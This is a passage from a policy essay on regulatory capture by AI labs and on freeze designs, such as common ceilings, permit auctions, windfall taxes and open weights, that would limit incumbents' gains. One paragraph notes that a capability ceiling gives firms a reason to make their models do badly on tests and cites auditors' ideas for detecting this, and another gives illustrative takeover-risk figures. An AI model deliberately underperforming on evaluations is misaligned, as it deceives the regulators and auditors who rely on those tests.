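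In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be firms that expect to profit from the rules meant to prevent one. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023. His firm would gain from light regulation, so the theory's point about self-interest also applies to opponents of regulation.

The comparison is imperfect because one person can belong to both groups. An executive may fear AI and also own shares that a freeze would make more valuable. Yandle's example is still useful because the two groups want different policies and enforcement. Baptists want people to drink less every day and the police to arrest bootleggers, while bootleggers want the shops closed on Sundays and the police to leave them alone. Disagreements over enforcement can therefore reveal more about supporters' motives than a shared slogan does.

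### The capture charges of 2025 and 2026

Together, these theories make a serious case against rules that incumbents support. The labs know more about frontier models than any regulator, so officials depend on them for advice. *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complex certification process. Even without lies or bribes, a rule written with their help could resemble what they already do, and new firms would then bear most of the extra cost. If the rule also froze training, incumbents could keep selling their existing models while the law blocked better ones.

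While he was still the White House's AI adviser, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Jon Decker of the conservative group American Commitment quotes him with approval in the Washington Examiner's *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026). Decker says Anthropic is trying to "pull the ladder up" by supporting new liability, disclosure laws and limits on chip exports.

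Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation of technology, reacted similarly to the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) summarises his view that it was outrageous for the two leading American labs to ask for constraints on the whole sector. His deeper objection, which does not depend on whether the labs would gain, is that a global pacing body would not constrain China and would leave the US more vulnerable.

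Critics on the left worry about the same firms but want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but objects that the proposals "all benefit Anthropic", that Anthropic could abandon them when they became inconvenient, and that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay taking the company public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also thinks that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it.

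Karpf is particularly sceptical of Amodei's plan to embed outside evaluators in the labs. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the lab's employees, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the lab. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Bank supervisors also work inside the firms they watch, but the government puts them there and can punish the bank.

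Carney (2026) argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that "capture" is too generous a word, because it implies that somebody else created the regulations and the industry took them over later. In Carney's view, big business created them. This fits Hassabis's plan fairly well but the state laws less well, since legislators wrote the first drafts and parts of the industry fought them.

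Groups outside the AI industry could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies whose work AI may threaten. Such groups might try to keep a freeze in place after the incumbent labs wanted it lifted, in which case capture would hurt the incumbents.

### How AI firms influence policy

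The most useful direct evidence comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly in the United States, and invited nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee looked at a list of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI.

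| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting a firm's own safety practices as the standard | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings with officials | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| The social or technical status of AI executives and engineers | 7 |
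| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of these channels don't involve exchanging money for votes. One interviewee thought companies like to argue over technical details because they have all the data, and compared them to an army debating strategy with civilians. Officials who rely on a company to explain a risk may also come to rely on it for the solution.

The interviews give less support to the claim that incumbents want strict rules to exclude rivals. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed firms using AI policy to affect competition, and two were sceptical. One argued that legal barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, since the cost keeps most newcomers out anyway. The other thought that AI companies had not yet built businesses worth protecting.

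The second argument is out of date now that Anthropic's revenue is $17 billion a quarter. The first is still reasonable for small start-ups, but a legal barrier could matter a great deal to a challenger that has already raised the billion. The study also records what experts believed, not what the firms intended or achieved. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy at the time.

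### Benefit, motive and harm

People who accuse a lab of regulatory capture often claim that a rule would benefit the lab, that the lab supports it for that reason, and that the rule is therefore bad, but each of these claims can be true without the others.

Whether an incumbent would benefit depends on how the rule affects costs, prices and rivals. A stop on all training would protect an incumbent's lead, while a common ceiling would let challengers catch up. Executives' public statements can't settle this, and a firm may misjudge its own interests. Anthropic might support a rule expecting it to be costly and then profit from it, or the reverse.

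A firm's support for a rule is often weak evidence of its motive, because safety-minded and profit-driven firms will often support the same rule. Suppose a firm that cares mainly about safety would endorse a certain rule 90% of the time, and one that cares only about profit would endorse it 80% of the time because it would hurt rivals. An observer who thought the two motives equally likely should, after seeing an endorsement, raise the probability of the safety motive from 50% to only 53%. If the rule would instead be expensive for the firm, so that the safety-minded firm would endorse it 60% of the time and the profit-driven one 10%, the probability should rise to 86%. These percentages are invented, but they show why an endorsement is much stronger evidence of a safety motive when the rule would cost the firm money.

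A licensing rule is bad if the harm from weaker competition outweighs its benefits to the public. The chemical company DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in the 1980s, when it was well placed to sell substitutes. DuPont may have expected to profit, but the resulting treaty is still among the most successful environmental agreements. An executive can also sincerely support a rule that does great damage.

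Wei and colleagues include the third claim in their definition of capture, which requires industry influence to produce a policy that goes against the public interest. By that standard, evidence that OpenAI asked for a freeze and would make money from it is not enough to show that the freeze is capture.

Sacks's charge is mainly about motive, and Thierer's deeper objection is that the policy would be harmful. Karpf largely grants that Amodei has good intentions but argues that the proposals would benefit Anthropic and leave the industry regulating itself. Evidence that Amodei is sincere would therefore answer Sacks's charge but not Karpf's argument.

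### Four tests of motive

Four questions can help to tell whether a firm supports a rule for safety or for profit. They ask whether it backs versions that cost it money, accepts exemptions for small rivals, acts before the law compels it to, and agrees with people who have no stake in the outcome. The public record gives mixed answers:

| | Backs costly versions | Accepts exemptions | Acts early | Agrees with people who have no stake |
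|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sometimes | Yes, but not for well-funded challengers | Yes | On testing, less on independence |
| OpenAI | Rarely | Yes | Yes, after incidents | On testing, less on binding approval |
| Google DeepMind | Only in a later phase | Yes, below the frontier | Some voluntary commitments | On testing, less on independence |

#### Costly versions

The best evidence against the capture objection in Anthropic's case is the waiting period it has proposed for new models, which would mostly slow the firm at the frontier. In late 2026, that was often Anthropic. Amodei also wants companies that comply with federal rules to remain open to lawsuits. A power to block releases could cost a lab even more, because a delay would cut into the few months in which it recovers much of a new model's cost.

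Other parts of Anthropic's record are less impressive. It sought weaker enforcement in SB 1047. Anthropic also disputed the standard officials applied when the government took its Fable and Mythos models offline in 2026. It may have been right, but a firm can easily support a blocking power in principle and object each time the government uses it. The chip export controls it favours reduce Nvidia's sales but cost Anthropic little.

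OpenAI does poorly on this test. It opposed SB 1047, tried to keep its models out of the EU's "high risk" category and argued against compulsory approvals. But this record also counts against the theory that OpenAI wants licensing to shut out competitors, because a firm with that plan should have welcomed at least some of these rules. OpenAI looks more like a company that favours regulation in general but tries to avoid expensive rules, which is a common form of self-interest.

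Hassabis's plan would cost Google little while it remained voluntary, but a compulsory 30-day review could cost more. If the review delayed the release of a model that earned $1 billion a month by the full 30 days, Google would lose up to $1 billion. It would lose close to nothing if it could carry out the review while preparing the launch.

#### Exemptions for small rivals

All three firms pass this test on paper. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal applied to models above a capability threshold, Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and Anthropic supported the revenue threshold in SB 53. But passing is weaker evidence than it seems, because universities and small start-ups don't threaten incumbents, who lose nothing by exempting them. A well-funded challenger does threaten them, and under Hassabis's plan it would lose its exemption just as its models became good enough to compete.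 It could lose the exemption even earlier under Anthropic's framework, which also counts spending on research.

Covering such challengers makes sense for safety, so a more revealing test of incumbents' motives would be their willingness to help pay for challengers' evaluations or to let challengers rely on tests of similar models. None of the three has firmly committed to either, although Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for evaluators.

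#### Acting early

Anthropic postponed a pretraining run and offered outside evaluators access before any law required it to, and OpenAI paused some of its training twice. OpenAI also submitted its Astra model to a voluntary government review. "But we of course did it," Altman told Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The review was perhaps not entirely voluntary, because the administration had restricted access to both companies' models over the summer and refusing would have been risky.

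Firms that act early can also shape the rules. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that large companies want laws that match their existing practices, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. Karpf sees the same pattern in Anthropic's support for compulsory audits of the kind it already undergoes. An early commitment is therefore convincing evidence of a safety motive only if the firm keeps it after rivals refuse to follow and the law fails to pass.

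#### People with no stake

Most experts on frontier AI have ties to the industry, but some have much less to gain from a licence than the labs do. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a non-profit safety organisation, saw the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, as Hassabis proposed. But he wanted a clear plan for making it compulsory, with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommends accepting a plan that AI executives presented to heads of government, but adding enforcement and roles for government and civil society.

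These critics agree with the labs that outsiders should test frontier models, but disagree about who should pay the testers, who should choose the standards and what should happen to a firm that fails the tests. Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers would be expected to disagree on these points. The labs' preference for arrangements they help to run is some evidence of self-interest, though they may also believe that governments lack the expertise. Anthropic's removal of evidence from METR's October assessment illustrates why the evaluators' independence matters.

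Not everyone without a stake wants stricter rules. Thierer, for example, objects to a global pacing body for reasons that don't depend on owning an AI company. The test works best where disinterested people broadly agree, and they don't broadly agree on a training freeze.

### When lobbying against rules is capture

Stigler's critics and successors widened the theory to cover industries that prevent regulation. A factory that persuades the government not to limit its pollution profits at the public's expense, as does a licensed taxi company that persuades a city not to license competitors. Wei and colleagues count both as capture. They also question whether some accusations of capture in AI are sincere, since these come from companies and investors that would profit from weak rules.

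There is more evidence of AI companies lobbying to weaken regulation than of them trying to use it to keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues found that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Their interviewees described efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising its compute thresholds. Challengers lobbied too, including the French start-up Mistral, which sought an exemption with the help of Cédric O, a former government minister who had become one of its co-founders.

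Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of capture methods in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. These are arguments for less regulation rather than for a licence that would keep out competitors. The study describes tactics but doesn't measure how often companies succeed, and its totals depend partly on the choice of articles.

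Safety work can serve the same purpose. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how companies use privacy tools, evaluations and alignment techniques to influence the law as well as to make their products safer. For example, a lab might cite its own tests as proof that it doesn't need a regulator. An incumbent could therefore use the same safety programme to argue for rules its rivals cannot meet or against rules it would have to follow.

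A purely self-interested incumbent might lobby for a training freeze and later lobby to end it early, whether or not the safety problems had been solved. It would gain most from a short freeze that also bound its rivals.

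## Freeze designs that would limit the gain to incumbents

An incumbent gains from a freeze because it stops paying for new training, it sells its existing models for longer, and the law holds back its rivals. Legislators could take away much of that gain by letting competitors in, or by charging or taxing the incumbent without changing its market position. The choice affects safety because letting more firms reach the frontier gives regulators more firms to watch.

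### Writing the freeze itself

#### One ceiling for every firm

A common ceiling removes the incumbent's protected lead, since the leader has to wait while others may still advance. The leader would still save its training costs, which were 10 a year in the two-firm example, and would keep that money until equally good rivals forced its prices down.

The labs have not asked for exactly this design. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Under a common ceiling, however, the leader loses more of that advantage each month. Amodei's November principles come closer because they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But they would block only models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities, so a leader with strong safety research could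 keep moving ahead.

A ceiling on capability also gives firms a reason to make their models do badly on tests. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and by using AI systems to search the firms' research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

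#### Covering internal models

A ceiling that covers internal models as well as products stops the leader from building a hidden lead. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal AI law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), treats internal use as deployment for safety reasons, because a model can become dangerous inside a lab before the public sees it. Under the plan, developers would report every quarter on how much of their research AI systems do, and would report any major change within four business days.

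Lifland and colleagues would police internal work by controlling how firms use their chips. In the simplest version, a temporary pause, firms would have to use all their computing to serve outside customers. In a longer-lasting version, at least 70% would go to outside customers, at least 25% to safety research, and no more than 5% to everything else. Firms would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a firm that used it to improve its models would pay the full cost and hand the results to its competitors. Auditors would therefore not need to judge whether each project was really about safety.

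These minimum shares would also reduce the windfall. A firm that must use 70% of its chips for customers has to find enough customers, which pushes prices down. IFP, a think tank that promotes innovation, proposes a milder version that would give firms incentives to move computing from automated AI research to serving users once that research crossed a danger threshold. Either way, customers would receive some of the money that firms saved on training.

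A rule that lets every firm use the same percentage of its computing to improve its models can still favour the larger firm. Suppose an incumbent has 100 units of computing and a challenger has 10. If the limit is 5%, the incumbent can use 5 units to improve its models and the challenger only half a unit, and the challenger may not have enough customers to use the rest of its computing. If the rule exempts the challenger, it can use all 10 units to improve its models, twice as much as the incumbent. Whether the rule protects the incumbent depends largely on which firms it covers.

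Another of Lifland and colleagues' options would bar firms from using an AI system for research until some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months. A lab would lose the advantage of having the best AI research assistant. If the limit applied only to the leaders, a challenger could even have better tools than they did, since the best open-weight model matched closed models that were only about three months old. Enforcement would be intrusive, because auditors would have to examine how people used a model and decide whether that counted as AI research.

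#### An expiry date

An expiry date, which ends the freeze unless legislators vote to renew it, would limit incumbents' gain under some kinds of freeze but not others. If a stop on all training raised an incumbent's yearly profit from 5 to 15 and prices stayed the same, ending the freeze after two years instead of four would halve the firm's total gain from 40 to 20.

Rivals catch up under a common ceiling, so ending the freeze early can help the incumbent. In the earlier example of falling prices, the incumbent would gain 15 from a two-year freeze but only 13 from a four-year one.

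Foreign competition also limits how long a US-only freeze could last. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if US firms halted. ARI's plan would expire after nine years, following an official review. That is reasonable for an inspection system but much too long for a freeze that binds only US firms.

The date may arrive before researchers have solved the safety problem that justified the freeze. Firms would also prepare for it by stockpiling chips and untested methods. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a long international agreement broke down, the computing power left unused under it could cause very fast progress. Raising the ceiling in small steps would make the jump smaller, but each step would set off a new lobbying fight.

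#### Decisions by people outside the labs

Whoever runs the freeze decides when it starts, where to set the ceiling and which models count. A small change to any of these could be worth billions to an incumbent. ARI would let developers advise on safety standards but leave every decision about them to the government. Government examiners would do all the inspections at first. If private inspectors joined later, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no inspector could rely too heavily on one client. Examiners would rotate between firms and face limits on taking jobs at labs they had examined.

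Such a body would be hard to staff. Karpf reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Paying 100 examiners that much would cost $40 million a year, no more than Anthropic gave to one political group. Ordinary government pay scales are therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the total cost. ARI suggests using the special pay and hiring powers of a national laboratory.

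Evaluators the labs invite in are easier to find but weaker. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who objects that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". During a freeze, an evaluator in that position could report a violation but not stop it.

Keeping the labs out of these decisions doesn't guarantee fairness between them. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a freeze relied on assessors' judgments of risk, a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. They see less danger in limits on computing, because violations are easier to prove. Courts offer some protection too, since under ARI's plan an emergency order to stop training would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it.

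### Who gets scarce training permits

A government might let a few firms train above the ceiling, perhaps to test whether raising it is safe. Suppose the government issues two permits, and five firms value a permit at $10 billion, $8 billion, $5 billion, $3 billion and $1 billion.

If the government gives the permits to the two firms that value them most, it hands them permits worth $18 billion to them. It could instead auction the permits, with the two highest bidders each paying the highest losing bid. A winner's own bid doesn't set the price it pays, so each firm has good reason to bid what a permit is worth to it. Each winner pays $5 billion, so the government receives $10 billion and the winners keep $8 billion between them.

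The auction recovers more than half of the windfall, but the same two firms still get the permits. If they are the incumbents, no new firm enters. To let one in, the government could reserve one permit for a firm that doesn't yet have a frontier model. The three challengers would compete for it, and the one that values it at $5 billion would win and pay $3 billion. The two incumbents would compete for the other permit, which would sell for $8 billion.

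| Method | Winners' valuations | Government receives | Winners keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to the two firms that value permits most | $10 billion and $8 billion | Nothing | $18 billion |
| Auction | $10 billion and $8 billion | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| Auction with one permit reserved | $10 billion and $5 billion | $11 billion | $4 billion |

In this case the reserve raises more money, because it makes the incumbents bid against each other for a single permit. With other valuations it could easily raise less. The reserve also moves a permit from a firm that values it at $8 billion to one that values it at $5 billion. The $3 billion difference may not be a loss to the public, because an incumbent may value a permit partly for keeping a challenger out. If that accounts for $3 billion of its bid, the public loses nothing from the switch and gains a competitor.

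An auction selects firms that can pay, which may not be the safest. Regulators would first have to decide which firms were safe enough to bid, and a reserved permit would pressure them to approve a weak applicant.

#### Free emissions permits in Europe

From 2005, power companies in the EU needed a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. The permits were valuable, but governments gave most of them free to these established firms. *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) examines what happened to prices.

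A typical coal plant emits about 0.85 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour of electricity. If a permit for one tonne sells for €20, the plant uses €17 of permits per megawatt-hour. A company that got the permits free could have sold them instead, so it still counts the €17 as a cost when it sets its price. Sijm and colleagues estimated that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60% to 100% of such costs to customers through electricity prices, even though they had received the permits free.

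Sijm and colleagues also modelled the profits of power companies in Belgium and France. With permits at €20, free allocation was worth between €5.3 billion and €7.7 billion a year. The model ignored new investment, and they treat its figures only as a guide to the size of the effect.

Selling the permits might not have recovered the whole gain. In a version of the model with perfect competition and fixed demand, emissions trading nearly doubled the industry's profits, adding €13.6 billion. Free permits accounted for €7.7 billion, and higher electricity prices for the other €5.9 billion, which companies would have earned even if they had bought every permit. Nuclear operators did especially well because they needed few permits but sold at the higher price. In versions where large producers held back output to raise prices, the gain from higher electricity prices disappeared, and almost all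 of the windfall came from the free permits.

An AI incumbent during a freeze would be in much the same position as a nuclear operator. The incumbent would already have a model to sell, need no permit to sell it, and profit because other firms could not build a better one. A permit auction would recover the value of new training rights but none of this profit.

Basing free permits on past activity can also encourage the activity governments want to limit. Sijm and colleagues note that power companies had a reason to produce more if they expected their current emissions to determine how many free permits they got later. AI firms would also have a reason to train more before the freeze if they expected training permits in proportion to their past computing.

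Governments gave large emitters free permits to win their support. In 2013, the EU made auctions the normal way for power companies to get permits. ECN, a Dutch energy research centre, had considered giving the free permits to electricity consumers, so that companies would have to buy them from their own customers. The equivalent for AI would be to give training permits to universities or public bodies, which could sell them or choose a partner.

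#### Reserved slots at airports

Airports show what can go wrong when regulators reserve only a little for newcomers. At crowded airports, an airline needs a slot, the right to take off or land at a certain time. Under EU rules that date from 1993, an airline that uses a slot at least 80% of the time can keep it for the next equivalent season. New slots and those that airlines give up go into a pool, and new entrants have first claim on half of it.

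At a full airport, very few slots reach the pool. If airlines hold 1,000 slots and give up 10, newcomers have first claim on 5, or 0.5% of the total. An airline also stopped counting as a new entrant once it had a handful of slots a day at the airport, long before it could challenge the dominant carrier. In 2011 the European Commission proposed widening the definition of a new entrant so that entrants could grow into stronger competitors.

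The United States had a similar experience. In the mid-1980s, the government let airlines keep and trade their existing slots at four crowded airports, but set aside about 5% for a lottery among newcomers and small carriers. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 1996 that American and United had raised their combined share of domestic slots at Chicago's O'Hare airport from about two thirds to almost nine tenths in ten years.

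A reserve of training permits would therefore need to be a share of all permits, not just of those that incumbents give up. Permits would have to expire, and challengers would have to be barred from selling theirs to incumbents. A "use it or lose it" rule would be a mistake, because an AI firm might train a dangerous model just to keep its permit. In early 2020, airlines flew nearly empty planes to protect their airport slots until the EU suspended its rule requiring them to use 80% of those slots.

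### Taxing the extra profit

An excess-profits tax takes a share of a firm's profit above a normal level. In 2022, the EU introduced a temporary levy of at least 33% on fossil-fuel companies' profits above 120% of their recent average. In the two-firm example, where a freeze raises profit from 5 to 15, the levy would apply to profit above 6, so the firm would pay 3 and keep 12. At a rate of 80%, it would keep about 8. Unlike a permit auction, the tax applies to profit from models already on sale.

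The normal level of profit is hard to set for a young company. Anthropic had an operating profit in one quarter of 2026 and a loss in the next, so an average of its past profits would be close to zero. The tax would then treat nearly all of its later profit as excess, including profit from better products. The government could instead count a fixed return on the money invested in the firm as normal profit. During the Second World War, the United States let companies calculate their normal profit from either past earnings or invested capital.

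A heavy profits tax also encourages spending, since at a rate of 80%, each extra deductible dollar spent on sales staff costs the firm only 20 cents after tax. Cigarette makers found new ways to spend their advertising savings even without this incentive. Legislators could favor safety research by letting firms deduct additional spending on it but not additional spending on marketing, though auditors would then have to distinguish between the two.

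The tax has a safety advantage because it brings no new firms to the frontier. It also weakens an incumbent's financial reason to lobby for a freeze, which might help the public trust those who ask for one. But it gives the treasury a reason to prolong the freeze, and a firm that expects a heavy tax may oppose a freeze it would otherwise have accepted.

#### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any profits that are extremely large relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In their illustrative schedule, a firm owes nothing on annual profit up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything higher.

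The clause would collect almost nothing during a freeze. Gross world product is well over $100 trillion, so a firm would have to earn more than $100 billion a year before it owed anything. Anthropic might earn $30 billion during a permanent freeze, far below that threshold, and even a firm with a profit of $200 billion would owe only about $1 billion. The high threshold suits the purpose O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind, which was to share the gains from AI that transforms the world economy.

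A freeze could use the same idea with a lower threshold. Firms that asked for a freeze could sign a contract to give up most of their profit above an agreed forecast. Signing before a firm knew whether it would lead the market would also be better evidence of its motives than a statement of support. But outsiders would have little power over a firm that refused to sign, so the tax is more dependable.

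### Keeping other firms in the market

#### Equal access to incumbents' models

A challenger that cannot train a better model may have to build its product on an incumbent's. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes rules to protect such customers. Under these rules, providers could not discriminate unfairly against them on price, speed or quality, cut them off for competing with the provider elsewhere, or use their data to copy their products. Customers paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before.

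The main example in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* is Windsurf, which sold an AI coding tool. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company about to join a rival. Under a neutrality rule, AI providers could still offer different tiers of service but would have to treat customers equally within each tier, so Anthropic could not have restricted Windsurf because of the rumoured sale.

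The case for the rule is stronger during a freeze, when customers can no longer hope that another lab will soon release something better. *AI Neutrality* (2026) argues that a provider's market power grows as its technology becomes essential to commerce.

Equal access limits an incumbent's power over the firms that build on its model more than it limits the incumbent's profit from the model. Suppose an incumbent charges every maker of legal assistants $75 per customer, including its own legal-assistant division, and that division sells the product for $80. The incumbent has treated everyone equally, yet a competitor that matches the $80 price has only $5 per customer to cover all its other costs. The incumbent can accept that margin in its own division because the $75 the division pays stays inside the company. To prevent this, regulators would have to examine prices as well as discrimination.

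The rule also needs a safety exception, since providers must be able to cut off a customer who uses a model for cyberattacks. An incumbent could misuse this exception to cut off a rival, but a quick appeal to an independent body would help. Access would be suspended during the appeal only if the danger was serious.

#### Public computing and testing

A government could also buy computing capacity and offer it to challengers and universities. It might get a good price during a freeze, when incumbents would have spare chips to rent out. But the sums are large. $1 billion would cover about nine days of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. It would also pay for about ten final training runs of 10²⁶ operations, at around $100 million each, though not for all the experiments before them.

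Public computing reduces incumbents' profits indirectly, by helping challengers catch up below a common ceiling, which lowers incumbents' prices. Under a stop on all training, it would mostly help firms run and adapt existing models. It also has a safety advantage. A regulator could enforce a ceiling more easily on challengers in a public data centre than on those with private ones, because the government can see what happens on its own machines.

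Public testing would reduce the fixed cost of a licence, as the shared levy described earlier would, but the government would also need enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that under OpenAI's proposal for federal testing, a developer could release a model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. If evaluators can test eight models a quarter and firms submit 12, four could be released before their tests are finished.

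#### Acquisitions and exclusive contracts

A freeze would leave some challengers short of cash while incumbents saved money on training. Incumbents could then buy those challengers cheaply, which would weaken even a permit auction by removing competing bids. If the firm that values a permit at $10 billion bought the one that values it at $5 billion, the highest losing bid would fall to $3 billion and the auction would raise $6 billion instead of $10 billion.

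Legislators could bar incumbents from buying AI developers during the freeze unless the buyer could show that the deal would not harm competition. The ban would have to cover hiring and licensing deals as well as ordinary takeovers. After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July 2025, Google got much of what it wanted from the company without buying it, by hiring its chief executive and some of its researchers and paying about $2.4 billion to license its technology. Another start-up bought what was left.

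Firms that make AI applications are also acquisition targets. When Ramzanali and Wheeler wrote in May, SpaceX, which owns xAI, had signalled that it would buy Cursor, the leading independent coding tool. DevOps.com reported in December 2026 that SpaceX had since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build.

A ban on acquisitions hurts challengers, because many investors expect to get their money back by selling to a larger company. Suppose a challenger has a 10% chance of reaching the frontier, and that chance makes it worth $10 billion. Investors also see a 30% chance that an incumbent will buy it for $5 billion if it fails. The possible sale adds about $1.35 billion to its value (90% × 30% × $5 billion), which a ban would remove. A ban could also reduce safety, because a bankrupt developer's model weights might go to a careless buyer instead of a well-protected lab.

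Exclusive computing contracts can keep rivals out without any acquisition. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* describes how preferential access and long-term contracts turn computing power into a barrier to competitors. CSET's first policy goal is more competition among computing providers. During a freeze, a government could require firms to rent out idle chips at market prices. Incumbents with large commitments might welcome the income. Regulators would have to keep a register of large rentals, or someone could use the chips to train models in secret.

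### Compulsory open weights

Jake Gold, a software engineer, proposes a much more radical rule in *An open letter to Dario* (2026). He asks Amodei to support a law requiring open weights for any model that a company offers to the public. Companies could keep internal and research models private. Gold thinks every alternative would end in regulatory capture, but that the labs could not game an open-weights law.

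The rule would remove more of the incumbents' gain than any other design here. Once the weights were public, competition from other hosts would push the price of an incumbent's model down towards the cost of running it. Gold also expects the rule to slow frontier progress, presumably because firms would invest less in models they had to give away.

Existing open-weight models have had a smaller effect on revenue. Brookings cites research by MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open ones are often cheaper and nearly as good. But Gold's rule would do more than add free alternatives, because customers could keep using Claude itself and buy it from a cheaper host.

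If the law covered only future models, it would change almost nothing during a freeze, because there would be few new models to publish. To remove the windfall, it would have to cover models already on sale. Firms would probably then sue for compensation, since the US Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property.

Firms could also get around the rule, despite Gold's confidence. Internal models would be exempt, so a lab could stop selling access to its best model and sell the model's work instead, such as finished software or drug designs. Outsiders would then know less about the frontier than they do now. The law would have to define carefully what it means to offer a model to the public.

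#### If a release turns out to be a mistake

The main safety objection to open weights is that nobody can undo a release. Gupta's *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter* identifies this as Amodei's real objection. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes the tradeoff, in which users can truly own their AI but nobody can keep it from criminals.

Gold's rule makes this problem worse than voluntary publication does. A developer with doubts about a model can currently sell supervised access to it. Under the rule, it would have to publish the weights or keep the model off the market, and careless developers would publish.

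A law could keep some of the benefit and avoid much of the danger by making incumbents license their weights to a few competing hosts with good security. Customers would have a choice of sellers, and regulators could still order every copy offline. A 1956 settlement set a precedent by making the telephone company AT&T license the patents of its research arm, Bell Labs, free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that the licences led to more invention, mainly by small and young companies. But they found no such increase in the telephone-equipment industry, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. Licensed weights might similarly do little for competition if incumbents kept control of customers and computing.

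Licensing would still create more places from which someone could steal a model. Three equally secure hosts would offer roughly three times as many chances for theft as one.

### When more rivals make a freeze harder to monitor

Designs that help rivals catch up partly conflict with the purpose of the freeze, because they increase the number of firms at the frontier that could break the rules. Suppose each of these firms has a 5% chance per year of breaking the rules without getting caught. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 14% with three firms and 26% with six.

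The same problem appears in a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to limit each company's risk directly. For illustration, they suppose that good rules could hold the total risk of an AI takeover to about 40%, and calculate that three frontier companies could then each run an average risk of roughly 1% a month. At that rate, the total would reach 40% after about 17 months. With six companies, the total would reach 40% in half that time unless each company halved its risk to 0.5% a month. Lifland and colleagues concede that even 1% could be extremely hard to achieve.

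More firms would also give inspectors more work. ARI expects more developers and more types of risk to need examination over time. It thinks the government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably can't handle the volume of work, so it would eventually let accredited private inspectors help.

These figures overstate the conflict if regulators monitor computing rather than products. Regulators would have to watch any challenger with a huge cluster, because it could break the freeze whether or not it had caught up with the leaders. Catching up therefore adds less to their work than a new cluster does. But a challenger may be more tempted to cheat once it has caught up, because a small secret advance would then put it ahead of everyone.

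Having very few firms is also dangerous. A regulator that depends on two labs for its information is easier to mislead, and each lab has more power to resist a penalty if the economy relies on its model. Rivals can help with enforcement because they know what is technically possible and have a strong incentive to report a competitor that seems to be improving too fast. It is hard to say how many firms there can be before the extra risk of having more of them outweighs these benefits.

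Legislators can avoid much of the conflict by choosing designs that take money from incumbents without adding firms at the frontier. An excess-profits tax would do this, and so would a permit auction that sets none aside for new firms. Equal access to models mainly helps firms that build products, not those that train frontier models. These measures would leave the same few companies in control of the technology, which will not satisfy people who worry more about the labs' power than about their profits. Reserving a few permits for new firms, or letting challengers work in public data centres, would add competitors while regulators still knew how many there were and where they operated. Regulators could not keep track of new developers in this way if frontier models had open weights.

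| Design | What it takes from incumbents | More firms at the frontier? | Main cost in safety or enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
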